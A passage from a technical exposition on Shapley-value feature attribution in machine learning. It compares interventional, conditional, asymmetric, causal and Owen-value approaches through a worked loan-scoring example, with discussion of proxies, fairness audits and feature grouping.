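The two columns differ in only two rows, but every attribution changes. The postcode contributes 25 − 15 = 10 when it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders. It contributes 40 − 25 = 15 when it comes after savings and before income, which happens in a sixth of them. In all other orders, income is already known and the postcode adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore 10/3 + 15/6 = 5.83. Income also gets 5.83, since income and the postcode are interchangeable in the conditional column.

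Savings contribute 10 when they come first and 15 otherwise, so their attribution is 10 × 1/3 + 15 × 2/3 = 13.33. This is more than their interventional attribution of 12.5, because either income or the postcode is now enough to raise their contribution to 15. The three attributions sum to 25, apart from rounding.

The model does not use the postcode, but the postcode is not a null player, because knowing it raises the expected score from 15 to 25. Its Shapley value of 5.83 is therefore consistent with the Shapley axioms and violates only the separate requirement that unused features get zero.

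The same effect occurs in global attributions. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) discusses a value function that measures how much a set of features reduces the model's error. With this function, a feature gets zero importance only if it is independent of the outcome and of all the other features.

### The case for giving unused features zero

Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a fairness audit of a model that must not use a certain feature. The model does not use it, but the conditional value function still gives it a large attribution, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the model is sensitive to it. They also examined a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data about 442 patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the conditional value function gave non-zero attributions to the other seven as well.

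Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a causal argument for the same position. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. A higher income may lead an applicant to move to another district, but typing a higher income into the model's input form does not change the postcode field. Since the output depends only on what the form contains, we can measure an input's effect by setting it and leaving the distribution of the other fields alone, which is what the interventional value function does. We do not need to know how income and postcode affect each other in the world, because the only causal relation involved runs from the model's inputs to its output.

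Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP's interventional approximation is right and its conditional definition is wrong, so researchers who tried to estimate the conditional expectations more accurately were making SHAP worse.

Their experiments add little to this argument. They took linear models, defined the correct attribution of a feature as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and measured how far the Shapley values were from it. The conditional values were further away than the interventional ones, both on simulated data and on smartphone motion data. But in a linear model the interventional Shapley value equals this "correct" attribution by definition, so only estimation error could make them differ. Somebody who wants correlated features to share credit would also reject this definition of the correct attribution.

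### The case for letting proxies show

A feature can matter to the people a model affects even if the model does not use it. In redlining, lenders refused loans in certain districts, and therefore to many members of ethnic minorities, without using ethnicity as a criterion. If a model uses postcodes in this way and an auditor adds ethnicity as a feature, the interventional value function gives ethnicity an attribution of zero, but the conditional value function can give it a non-zero attribution because ethnicity helps to predict the postcode. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) connects this result with earlier work by Adler and others, who wanted audits to detect such indirect influence.

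Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that a feature the model does not use can receive a conditional attribution. Their example uses health survey data from 25,535 people and a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but when they added it to the explanation, it received an attribution and the importance of the other features fell. They suggest that such attributions could reveal a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers had removed, but concede that a simple correlation analysis can also identify proxies.

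However, conditional attributions can miss a proxy altogether. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) construct a case with one used feature $x_1$, which takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and an unused protected feature $x_2 = x_1^2$. Suppose the score is $x_1$. People with $x_2 = 4$ then have a score of 2 or −2, and people with $x_2 = 1$ have a score of 1 or −1. The average score is zero in both groups, so learning $x_2$ never changes the expected score, and the conditional attribution of $x_2$ is zero for everybody. But if the lender approves scores above 1.5, it approves half of the people with $x_2 = 4$ and nobody with $x_2 = 1$. A correlation analysis would also miss this, because the correlation between $x_2$ and the score is zero.

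Mougan and colleagues therefore train a classifier to guess a person's group from the attributions of all the other features. If these attributions are independent of the group, so are the original model's predictions, because efficiency makes each prediction the sum of its attributions plus a constant. In the example above, a classifier could identify the group from the size of $x_1$'s attribution.

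Hiabu and colleagues propose removing a protected feature's influence instead of measuring it. They split a trained model into a sum of terms, one for each feature and each combination of features, and delete every term that involves the protected feature. If the protected feature influences the other features but they do not influence it, the remaining model uses no information about it, directly or indirectly. The method requires developers to train the original model with the protected feature, which some lenders are not allowed to do.

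### Impossible applicants and unknown distributions

Both value functions have a drawback, which the next table shows for three loan models. The first is the familiar model, and the second uses the postcode in place of income, so $f = 10P + 10S + 20PS$. The third adds a term to the familiar model, $40I(1-P)$, which gives 40 extra points to anyone with a good income and a postcode of 0. The postcode always equals income, so no such person exists and all three models give every real applicant the same score.

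| Model | Value function | Income | Savings | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uses income | interventional | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| uses postcode instead | interventional | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| has the extra term | interventional | 22.5 | 12.5 | −10 |
| any of the three | conditional | 5.83 | 13.33 | 5.83 |

The third model's interventional attributions depend on scores for people who don't exist. The extra term raises the value of knowing income alone from 25 to 45, because half of the postcodes drawn from the data are 0. The applicant would be told that her postcode lowered her score by 10 points, although no real applicant's score would change if the lender deleted the term.

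Hiabu and colleagues note that two models can have different interventional attributions even if they agree wherever there are data. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset where an analyst has added the product of two features as a third feature. Almost every input that an interventional method constructs will then contain a wrong product, and the model has never learned what to predict for such inputs. Kumar and colleagues also cite an attack by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate against real people but not on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

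The conditional row has the opposite weakness. An auditor who finds 5.83 for the postcode can't tell whether the lender uses income, the postcode or both. This is a serious limitation for redlining, because the attribution shows only that postcodes and scores are related, which the auditor could have learned by comparing the scores of the two districts. To find out whether the model uses the postcode, she has to change the postcode and see whether the score changes.

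Conditional attributions are also difficult to compute. In the loan example we know the population exactly, but normally an analyst has to estimate how the absent features are distributed given the present ones, for every set of features. One approach is to average over the people in the data who match the explained person, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails when the data are sparse. If each of a patient's measurements is unique, any one of them identifies the patient, and therefore the exact prediction. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole total, so all features get equal attributions, whatever the model does. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of random noise was enough to cause this. Averaging over patients with similar measurements avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the patients have to be, and no threshold is obviously right.

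Other researchers assume that the data follow a normal distribution, or train a neural network to fill in the absent features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using networks pretrained for tabular data. Each of these approaches adds a second model, which has its own errors and is not shown to the reader of the attributions.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22. They add that conditional attributions depend on which features an analyst lists. If the analyst leaves the postcode out of the loan explanation, the attribution to income rises from 5.83 to 12.5, although the model and its scores are the same.

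Practice is also divided between the two versions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most commonly used open-source packages compute the interventional one. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, offers an interventional option and another that estimates conditional expectations from the training examples in each branch. Kumar and colleagues note that the branches contain no information about features outside the model. The second option therefore still assigns zero to the unused postcode.

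### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues reply to Kumar and colleagues that having two value functions is not a flaw, because the two suit different purposes. They recommend the interventional value function, which is "true to the model", for understanding a particular model, and the conditional one, which is "true to the data", for learning about the world. They support each recommendation with an example.

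The example for the model uses a logistic regression trained on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, the features were ranked by Shapley value, and up to ten were set to the population mean in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

This result was almost guaranteed, because the log-odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features. A feature's interventional attribution is therefore its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the log-odds change when the feature is set to the mean. No other ranking could have lowered the log-odds faster. The example does show that the conditional ranking can lead applicants to change features that have no effect on the decision, but not that real applicants could make the changes,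 or that the interventional ranking would do as well with a non-linear model.

An example of using attribution to explain the data comes from acute myeloid leukaemia, where biologists want to know which genes determine a patient's response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 at random as the true causes, and simulated the drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by average conditional attribution recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional attribution. If the Lasso has dropped a true cause in favour of a correlated gene, the conditional value function can still give the true cause some credit.

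A second experiment by Chen and colleagues weakens the case for conditional attributions. They replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. The interventional attributions of the Elastic Net recovered the true genes about as well as the conditional attributions of the Lasso. Training the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing for the conditional attributions took six hours. A biologist who wants to divide credit among correlated genes can therefore do so through the choice of model, at least when a linear model fits the data.

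The description "true to the data" is also too strong. The conditional value function averages the model's predictions and does not use the real outcomes. If a model predicts the same response for every patient, all conditional attributions are zero, even if the genes strongly affect the real response. These attributions use the data only to account for dependence among the features. Whether a feature is related to the outcome is a separate question, complicated by suppressor variables, which improve predictions without being related to the outcome themselves.

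"True to the model" also needs a qualification. The interventional attributions of the third loan model, with the extra term, correctly show how it would score someone with a good income and a postcode of 0. An engineer would want to know about this term if such people might apply next year, but it is no use to the present applicant. The practical choice is between explaining the model on all the inputs it could receive and explaining its predictions for the existing population. This makes Chen and colleagues' proposal more precise, but it doesn't remove Kumar and colleagues' objection, because a reader who has chosen the right value function for her purpose still has to deal with impossible inputs or an estimated distribution.

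### When the two value functions agree

The dispute does not arise if the features are mutually independent, because the two value functions are then equal and every unused feature is a null player under both. If the postcode were independent of income and savings, knowing it would leave the expected score at 15, and its attribution would be zero.

For weakly dependent features the difference can be small. Chen and colleagues simulate normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1, and explain the model $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1). With independent features both value functions give 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of $\rho$ and $x_1$ is independent of them, the conditional attributions are

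$$\phi_1 = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 + \rho/2, \qquad \phi_3 = 3 - \rho/2.$$

A correlation of 0.1 moves only 0.05 from $x_3$ to $x_2$. As the correlation approaches 1, both approach 2.5.

A table of pairwise correlations cannot establish that features are independent. Suppose that two 0/1 features are independent coin tosses and a third is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Every pair is independent, but any two features determine the third. If a model outputs the first feature, then for an input where that feature is 1, the conditional attributions are 1/3 for the first feature and 1/12 for each of the two unused features.

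Sarpong and Commey write that the value functions agree only when the features are mutually independent. This is true if they must agree for every possible model, but they can agree for a particular model even when the features are dependent. In Mougan and colleagues' example, $x_1$ determines $x_2$, and both value functions assign zero to $x_2$.

Chen and colleagues suggest re-expressing a model in terms of independent underlying factors, which would make the choice unnecessary. The attributions would then be for these factors, and an applicant might find it hard to relate a factor that mixes income and postcode to her own circumstances. Another proposal uses causal ordering, in which causes always come before their effects. If income determines the postcode, the postcode then gets an attribution of zero, even with the conditional value function.

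### What absence means in images, text and tables

So far, "absent" has meant that we pretend not to know a feature's value. The reasonable substitutes for it depend on the kind of data.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline because an object-recognition network's output for it is close to zero. Integrated Gradients multiplies the integrated gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. This difference is zero for a black pixel, so its attribution is always zero. If the network recognises a black cat against a white wall, the method can therefore attribute the output to the wall but not to the black parts of the cat.

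A one-pixel model shows that this problem is one of interpretation, not calculation. Let $x$ be the pixel's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let the model detect darkness, $f = 1 - x$. The input is black, so the output is 1. With a black baseline, the baseline output is also 1, so there is no difference to explain and an attribution of zero is correct. With a white baseline, the baseline output is 0 and the pixel's attribution is $(0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1$. Using a black baseline assumes that darkness is the absence of information, which is wrong for a model that detects darkness.

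Sarpong and Commey mention a blurred copy of the image as an alternative baseline. Blurring hardly changes a pixel in the middle of a large black patch, so that pixel would still get almost no attribution. They also describe averaging over baselines drawn from the training images. Most of those images will have another colour at the same position, so the black pixel can receive attribution. The attribution is then measured relative to a collection of unrelated images.

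In text, networks represent each word by a list of numbers called an embedding, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a list of zeros as the baseline. This corresponds to no actual word. Deleting words is easier to understand, but it changes the grammar of what remains. Take a sentiment model and the sentence "The film was not good". Suppose that the model gives it −1, "The film was good" +1, and "The film was" 0. To compute Shapley values for "not" and "good" we also need the score $s$ of the fragment "The film was not", and they come out as

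$$\phi_{\text{not}} = s/2 - 1, \qquad \phi_{\text{good}} = -s/2.$$

If the fragment scores 0, "good" gets an attribution of 0. If it scores −0.6, "good" gets 0.3 and "not" gets −1.3. The attributions for an ordinary sentence depend on how the model scores a fragment that hardly anybody would write. This is the same problem as with the impossible applicant.

A conditional value function would fill the gap with other words that fit the context. This keeps the sentence grammatical but requires a language model to supply the words. Sarpong and Commey list a paraphrase as another possible baseline. Since a paraphrase has the same meaning, a good sentiment model should give it nearly the same score, so the attributions would explain only the effect of the wording.

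In tables, a value can be missing from the record itself, and the gap may be informative. An applicant who leaves the income question blank may have no income or be unable to document it. Suppose a model adds 10 points for a good income, adds nothing for a low one, and subtracts 15 for a blank answer. If the attribution method represents an absent feature by a blank answer, a good income gets 10 − (−15) = 25 points, of which 15 are for answering the question. If the method draws incomes from other applicants, all of whom answered and half of whom have a good income, a good income gets 10 − 5 = 5 points.

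Blanks cause a different error if the software stores them as 0 and the baseline is also 0. A blank income then gets an attribution of zero, even if the model learned that people who leave the question blank often default. An analyst can separate the income amount from whether the applicant answered by adding a yes/no feature for the latter. But this feature and income are dependent, and an interventional value function will create combinations in which an applicant left the question blank and has a good income on record.

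## Symmetry and the way data are divided into features

Two players in a game are interchangeable if each adds the same amount to every group that contains neither of them. Symmetry requires that interchangeable players get equal shares:

$$v(T \cup \{i\}) = v(T \cup \{j\}) \ \text{ for every } T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi_i = \phi_j.$$

With the all-zero baseline, income and savings are interchangeable in the loan model, so each gets 20.

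Researchers also define symmetry in terms of the model itself. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) distinguish a weak version from a strong one. Both apply to models whose output stays the same when two features swap values, such as $f(x, y) = x + y$. Strong symmetry requires the two features to have equal attributions for every input, while weak symmetry requires this only for inputs in which they have the same value.

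Suppose a model adds the balances of two savings accounts, $x$ and $y$, in thousands of dollars. The applicant has 1 in the first and 3 in the second, and the baseline is zero for both. Strong symmetry and efficiency together give each account 2. But linearity lets us explain $x$ and $y$ as two separate models and add the results. Efficiency and zero attribution for unused features then give the first account 1 and the second 3. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use the same argument, with step functions in place of $x$ and $y$, to prove that strong symmetry is incompatible with the other three properties. Strong symmetry is also an odd property to want, because an empty account would get half the credit for the money in the other.

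The weak version is still too strong if the baseline values differ. If the applicant has 3 in both accounts and the baseline has 0 and 2, the same reasoning gives attributions of 3 and 1. Shanbhag and colleagues avoid this by requiring equal values in the baseline as well as in the input. For an interventional value function, the two features must also have matching distributions in the data.

The definition for games needs no such additions, because the value function already reflects the baseline and the data. However, it can count two features as symmetric even when the model uses them differently, as with income and the unused postcode under the conditional value function.

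### The case for equal treatment

Symmetry doesn't follow from consistency, so it has to be justified separately. The usual argument is that we should treat two features alike if we have no reason to favour one of them. Il Idrissi and colleagues express this in terms of probability by noting that the Shapley value corresponds to the maximum-entropy distribution over orders, which assumes the least about the order in which features arrive. A practical argument is that a lender who could choose the order could play down income by putting it first, which gives income 10 points instead of 30.

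Naudot and colleagues distinguish symmetry from weak anonymity, a less demanding property that requires only that renaming the features leaves their attributions unchanged. A method that always adds the leftmost column first violates both. But a method can use outside information, such as a causal graph, to treat interchangeable features differently and still satisfy weak anonymity, as long as the features are renamed in the graph too. The dispute is about whether such information ever justifies unequal treatment.

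### When one feature causes another

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) argue in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that a causal relation between features can justify giving them unequal credit. If income determines the postcode, the two are equally informative about the score, and symmetry requires them to share the credit equally. An analyst may prefer to credit only the cause. This argument covers only redundant features. If the data had no postcode column, income and savings would be interchangeable for this applicant without being redundant, and no causal relation between them would justify an unequal split of the joint bonus.

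Asymmetric Shapley values replace the equal weights on orders with weights $w(\pi)$ that sum to one:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\big[v(\text{features up to and including } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\big].$$

Asymmetric Shapley values satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player property however the feature orders are weighted, but they don't satisfy symmetry unless the weights are equal. The basic causal version gives equal weight to every order in which known causes precede their effects, and zero weight to all other orders. Frye and colleagues combine this weighting with the conditional value function.

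In the loan model, three orders put income before the postcode:

| Order | Income | Savings | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, postcode, savings | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| income, savings, postcode | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| savings, income, postcode | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| average | 11.67 | 13.33 | 0 |

Income gets the postcode's 5.83 points, and savings keep the 13.33 they had under the ordinary conditional value function. Kumar and colleagues write that a redundant effect then has no influence on the attributions of the other features, but this is not true when the permitted orders have equal weights. Without the postcode column, income and savings would get 12.5 each. Including the column puts income before savings in two of the three permitted orders, instead of one of two.

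Frye and colleagues tried the method on census data, with a neural network that predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features in the causal order. The later features include education, marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small global Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, worth about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. Sex predicts much of what the later features record, and it gets credit for that because it comes before them. The result depends on the causal order they assumed, which the data can't confirm.

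The right order also depends on the question. In a second experiment, they simulated two sets of university admissions. In the first, 62% of men and 38% of women got in, but only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the second, the figures were 64% and 36%, partly because men at the university recommended other men, which the data did not record. To test for discrimination beyond the choice of department, they put department before gender, although gender influences the choice of department. Gender's attribution was then about zero in the first set and clearly non-zero in the second. The test relies on the ethical judgement that gender may fairly affect admission through the choice of department.

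For time series, the obvious order is chronological. Frye and colleagues explained a network that detects epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded in 178 steps. The asymmetric Shapley values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while the ordinary ones stayed spread over the whole second. A neurologist could easily misread this, because each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of a much longer seizure or of normal activity, so the first 25 steps are no more informative than the others. They have larger values because they come first and the later steps add little information to them.

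### Keeping symmetry and changing the value function

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, reply that an analyst can use causal knowledge without giving up symmetry. They average over all orders equally but define the value function by what would happen if somebody set the known features to their values in the real world:

$$v(T) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_T = x_T)\big].$$

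The symbol $do$ distinguishes setting a value from observing it. If we observe a postcode of 1, we can infer a good income, but moving somebody to that district doesn't change her income. Raising her income does change her postcode, but the interventional value function leaves out such knock-on effects.

The next table compares the methods for two models, the usual one and one that uses the postcode instead of income. Each cell lists the attributions of income, savings and postcode.

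| Method | Model uses income | Model uses postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 12.5, 12.5, 0 | 0, 12.5, 12.5 |
| Conditional | 5.83, 13.33, 5.83 | 5.83, 13.33, 5.83 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 11.67, 13.33, 0 | 11.67, 13.33, 0 |
| Causal | 12.5, 12.5, 0 | 5.83, 13.33, 5.83 |

Causal Shapley values satisfy all the Shapley axioms, including symmetry, but they can give nonzero values to features the model does not use. When the model uses only the postcode, income gets 5.83 for its indirect effect. The asymmetric values violate symmetry and can also credit unused features. In the right-hand column, they give the postcode zero although the model uses it, so an auditor looking for redlining would see no evidence of it in these values.

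Causal Shapley values also reintroduce impossible applicants, because calculating the effect of setting only the postcode requires scoring people with a postcode of 1 and no income.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a model of bicycle rentals, in which the season affects the temperature. Suppose predicted rentals depend only on temperature and rise by 100 for each degree. On a mild winter day, the temperature is 2 degrees below the yearly average, while the winter average is 10 degrees below the yearly average. The model therefore predicts 200 fewer rentals than average for that day.

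| Method | Season | Temperature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | −200 | −200 |
| Causal, all orders | −500 | +300 | −200 |
| Causal, season first | −1,000 | +800 | −200 |

The last row compares the season with the year and then the day with its season. The middle row averages this with the opposite order, in which temperature comes first and gets the full −200. Heskes and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data from Washington, D.C. For a day in October 2012 and a day in December 2012, both at about 13 °C, a model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional attributions were nearly the same for both days, but the causal ones differed because 13 °C is cold for October and warm for December.

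They suggest that people tend to explain events this way, by comparing them with what is normal, but they did not test the attributions on users. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the model responds to would still need the first row.

### What causal knowledge each method needs

Asymmetric Shapley values need a causal order, which may be partial. If the analyst knows only that age precedes education, the method uses that and treats the other features equally. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing both kinds of values, causal Shapley values also require the analyst to state whether dependence among features she can't order comes from a hidden common cause. Obesity and sleep apnoea, for example, may go together because of a shared genetic predisposition or because each makes the other worse. Treating obesity would reduce sleep apnoea only in the second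 case.

This extra information matters most when the analyst knows nothing about the causal order of the features. In that case, asymmetric Shapley values are the same as ordinary conditional Shapley values, while causal Shapley values depend on why the features are dependent. They equal interventional Shapley values if hidden common causes explain all the dependence, and conditional Shapley values if the features influence each other.

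Dropping symmetry also makes attributions sensitive to very weak causal links. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent yes/no features is present. When the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. If an analyst adds a causal link of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the asymmetric values change to 0 and 1/2, while the causal Shapley values stay the same. The analyst could leave out a link known to be zero, but a very weak link would change the asymmetric values almost as much. Heskes and colleagues therefore think asymmetric values make sense mainly when the features have a clear order in time. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. Frye and colleagues regard it as a trade-off for flexibility and advise users to have experts check any causal assumption.

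### Duplicated features

Symmetry also takes the list of features as given. It guarantees equal treatment for each column in a table, but the number of columns often depends on how somebody happened to record the data.

Suppose the loan data contain $k$ identical income columns and one savings column. Under the conditional value function, one income column reveals as much as all of them. Savings therefore contribute 10 if they come before every income column, which happens in one order out of $k + 1$, and 15 otherwise:

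$$\phi_{\text{savings}} = \frac{10 + 15k}{k+1}.$$

The income columns share the rest of the 25 points equally.

| Income columns | Savings | Each income column | All income columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 13.33 | 5.83 | 11.67 |
| 9 | 14.5 | 1.17 | 10.5 |
| 99 | 14.95 | 0.10 | 10.05 |

With nine columns, savings ranks far ahead of every income column, although the applicant's score depends on income and savings in exactly the same way. The total for income falls much less than the value of each column, and it can't fall below 10.

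The total for income can also stay the same or rise as income columns are added. In a model without interactions, such as $20I + 20S$, savings get 10 and the income columns share 10, however many there are. But if a model gives 40 points to anyone with income or savings, income and savings get 5 each when there is one income column, while nine income columns get 9 together and leave savings with 1, so copying a column can take credit away from other features.

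Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model can therefore disagree if only one lists an exact proxy for a sensitive feature. Putting causes before their effects does not solve the problem for the other features. Savings still get 14.5 even if the other eight columns are effects of the first.

The interventional value function does better if the model uses only one of the columns, since the unused copies get zero and the other attributions don't change. But a trained model may rely on all of them. If the loan model uses the average of the nine columns instead of $I$, savings get 12.5 and each income column gets 1.39. The income columns add up to the right total, but a reader who looks at one column at a time will still underestimate income's contribution.

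### Categories, pixels and tokens

Exact copies are rare, but common ways of encoding data have similar effects. Most models can't use a category such as housing status directly, so analysts use one-hot encoding, which converts it into several yes/no columns, exactly one of which is 1 for each person. Suppose a third of applicants own their home outright, a third have a mortgage and a third rent, and a model gives them 30, 15 and 0 points respectively. The mean is 15, so an outright owner is 15 points above it.

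With one column per category, the model is $30 \times \text{own} + 15 \times \text{mortgage}$. The interventional attributions for the owner are 20 for "own", −5 for "mortgage" and 0 for "rent". Any one column is redundant given the other two, so analysts often leave one out. If they omit "own", the model becomes $30 - 15 \times \text{mortgage} - 30 \times \text{rent}$, and the attributions are 5 for "mortgage" and 10 for "rent". The attribution for "mortgage" changes sign, although every applicant's score stays the same. The attributions sum to 15 in both cases, and only this sum describes the effect of housing status.

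The number of pixels in an image depends on the camera's resolution. Suppose a product photograph contains an object of 400 pixels with a total attribution of 0.4, and a logo of 4 pixels with a total of 0.1. The average is 0.001 per pixel for the object and 0.025 for the logo. A heat map would show the logo 25 times brighter than the object, although the object contributed four times as much.

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, object that symmetry suits images badly because two pixels in different places are hardly ever interchangeable. The axiom therefore seldom constrains the attributions of pixels, but that doesn't make it wrong, since it requires nothing of features that are not interchangeable. The more serious problem is that readers rarely want to know about a single pixel.

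Text raises the same problem as merging conditions in the three-condition model, because language models divide text into tokens, which can be words or parts of words. Suppose a sentiment model outputs 1 for the full phrase "utterly unwatchable" and 0 if any part of it is missing. With one token per word, each word gets 1/2. If the software splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", each of the four tokens gets 1/4, and the total for "unwatchable" rises to 3/4.

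### Grouping features

The simplest remedy is to treat several columns as one player, so that they are all present or all absent together. With all income columns in one group, income and savings get 12.5 each, however many copies of the income column there are. Housing status gets 15 under both encodings, and "unwatchable" gets 1/2 however the software splits it. Grouping also prevents some impossible inputs. If an interventional value function takes all three housing columns from the same person, it never creates an applicant who both rents and owns her home.

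*groupShapley* (2021) proposes grouping features by type or by dependence, and demonstrates the method on a car insurance model. Grouping also requires much less computation, because the number of value-function evaluations depends on the number of groups. *groupShapley* includes a proof that, under certain conditions, a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' separate Shapley values.

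A group's value as a single player can differ from the sum of its members' separate values because each Harsanyi dividend is split equally among the players in its set. Suppose a set contains $m$ features from the group and $r$ from outside it. The group's members receive $m/(m+r)$ of the set's dividend in total if they are separate players, and the group receives $1/(1+r)$ if it is a single player. These fractions are equal if $m = 1$ or $r = 0$. The two values are therefore equal if no joint effect involves two or more of the group's members together with an outsider. Otherwise they differ, unless the differences cancel across sets. The phrase "utterly unwatchable" has a single dividend of 1, with $m = 3$ and $r = 1$, so the group's value is 3/4 if its tokens are separate players and 1/2 if it is a single player.

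A reader may still want to know how the credit is divided inside a group. The Owen value answers this by applying the Shapley rule twice, first between the groups and then within each one. It is the average of a feature's marginal contributions over all orders in which the members of each group stand next to each other. For a feature $i$ in group $G$, with $m$ groups in total,

$$\omega_i = \sum_{R}\sum_{K \subseteq G \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|K|!\,(|G|-|K|-1)!}{|G|!}\,\big[v(Q \cup K \cup \{i\}) - v(Q \cup K)\big],$$

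where $R$ runs over all collections of other groups and $Q$ contains all the features in those groups.

In the loan model with income and postcode as one group, four orders of the features keep the group together. Under the conditional value function, income contributes 10 or 0 when the group comes before savings and 15 or 0 when the group comes after, so its Owen value is the average, 25/4 = 6.25. The postcode also gets 6.25, and savings get 12.5. The members' values add up to the group's own Shapley value of 12.5, and *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) shows that this holds in general. The Owen value also takes less computation than the Shapley value. In an example from *ShapBPT* (2026), which applies the Owen value to nested image regions, six players are in groups of two, three and one, and the first player's Owen value is a weighted sum of 8 marginal contributions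 instead of the 32 needed for its Shapley value.

Naudot and colleagues show that the Owen value satisfies efficiency and the null-player property but violates symmetry. In the phrase example, all four tokens are interchangeable, but "utterly" gets 1/2 and each part of "unwatchable" gets 1/6. Symmetry still holds within each group. This is the intended result if words are the units that matter, and it means the attributions depend on the groups as much as on the model.

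For images, someone has to choose the regions that serve as features. Zhou and colleagues note that the official SHAP software cuts images into rectangles, which can split an object or merge it with its background. They propose using the edges in an image to find its regions, and report better results than seven other versions of SHAP on five image datasets and one tabular dataset. Whichever method an analyst uses, segmenting the same image differently can change a pixel's attribution, even with the same model.

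Grouping is easiest to justify when the columns cannot vary separately, as with housing categories, or when the finer division means nothing to the reader, as with parts of words. It is harder to justify for income and savings. They are correlated in most populations, which is a reason to group them, but an applicant can increase her savings without earning more, and a single attribution for "finances" would not show how much her savings contributed. Naudot and colleagues warn that each grouping defines a different game, so attributions from two reports are comparable only if both use the same grouping.

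## Linearity and the choice of model output

An attribution method is linear if, for any models $f$ and $g$ and any weights $a$ and $b$,

$$\phi_i(af + bg) = a\,\phi_i(f) + b\,\phi_i(g).$$

Additivity is slightly weaker, requiring this only for $a = b = 1$. It already implies that doubling a model doubles its attributions, since $2f = f + f$, and similar reasoning covers every fraction, so the difference has no practical importance. Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved an impossibility theorem about feature attribution, use "linear" for a different condition, which applies only to models without interactions.

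Integrated Gradients is linear because gradients and integrals are. Shapley values are linear with a single-baseline, interventional or conditional value function, provided that the models share the same baseline or data and the same list of features. The list matters in an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, who explain the output for a person with $x = y = 5$ in a population where almost everyone has $x = 1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2. When they treat $y^2$ and $x$ as models with one feature each, $y$ gets a conditional attribution of 22.5 from $y^2$ and nothing from $x$. In the sum $x + y^2$, $y$ gets only 13.25. The difference comes from changing the list, though they present it as a failure of linearity. If we include both features every time, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25.

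### Explaining an ensemble through its members

Suppose a lender averages the usual loan model with the one that uses the postcode in place of income. By linearity, each feature's interventional attribution in the ensemble is the average of its attributions in the two models. Income gets 6.25 (the average of 12.5 and 0), savings gets 12.5, and the postcode gets 6.25 (the average of 0 and 12.5).

Linearity can save a lot of computation. With 50 features, a direct calculation needs the value function for $2^{50}$ sets, or about $10^{15}$. A decision tree of depth three uses at most seven features, so it needs only $2^7 = 128$ sets, and a forest of 500 such trees needs 64,000. We can leave out the features a tree does not use because they get zero attribution under the interventional value function. With the conditional value function, every tree's explanation has to cover all 50 features. Sundararajan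 and Najmi report large failures of linearity on the diabetes data for an ensemble of two small trees.

Linearity also helps when a lender updates a model. Subtracting the old attributions from the new ones gives the attributions of the change in the applicant's score.

### Does the sum mean anything to the user?

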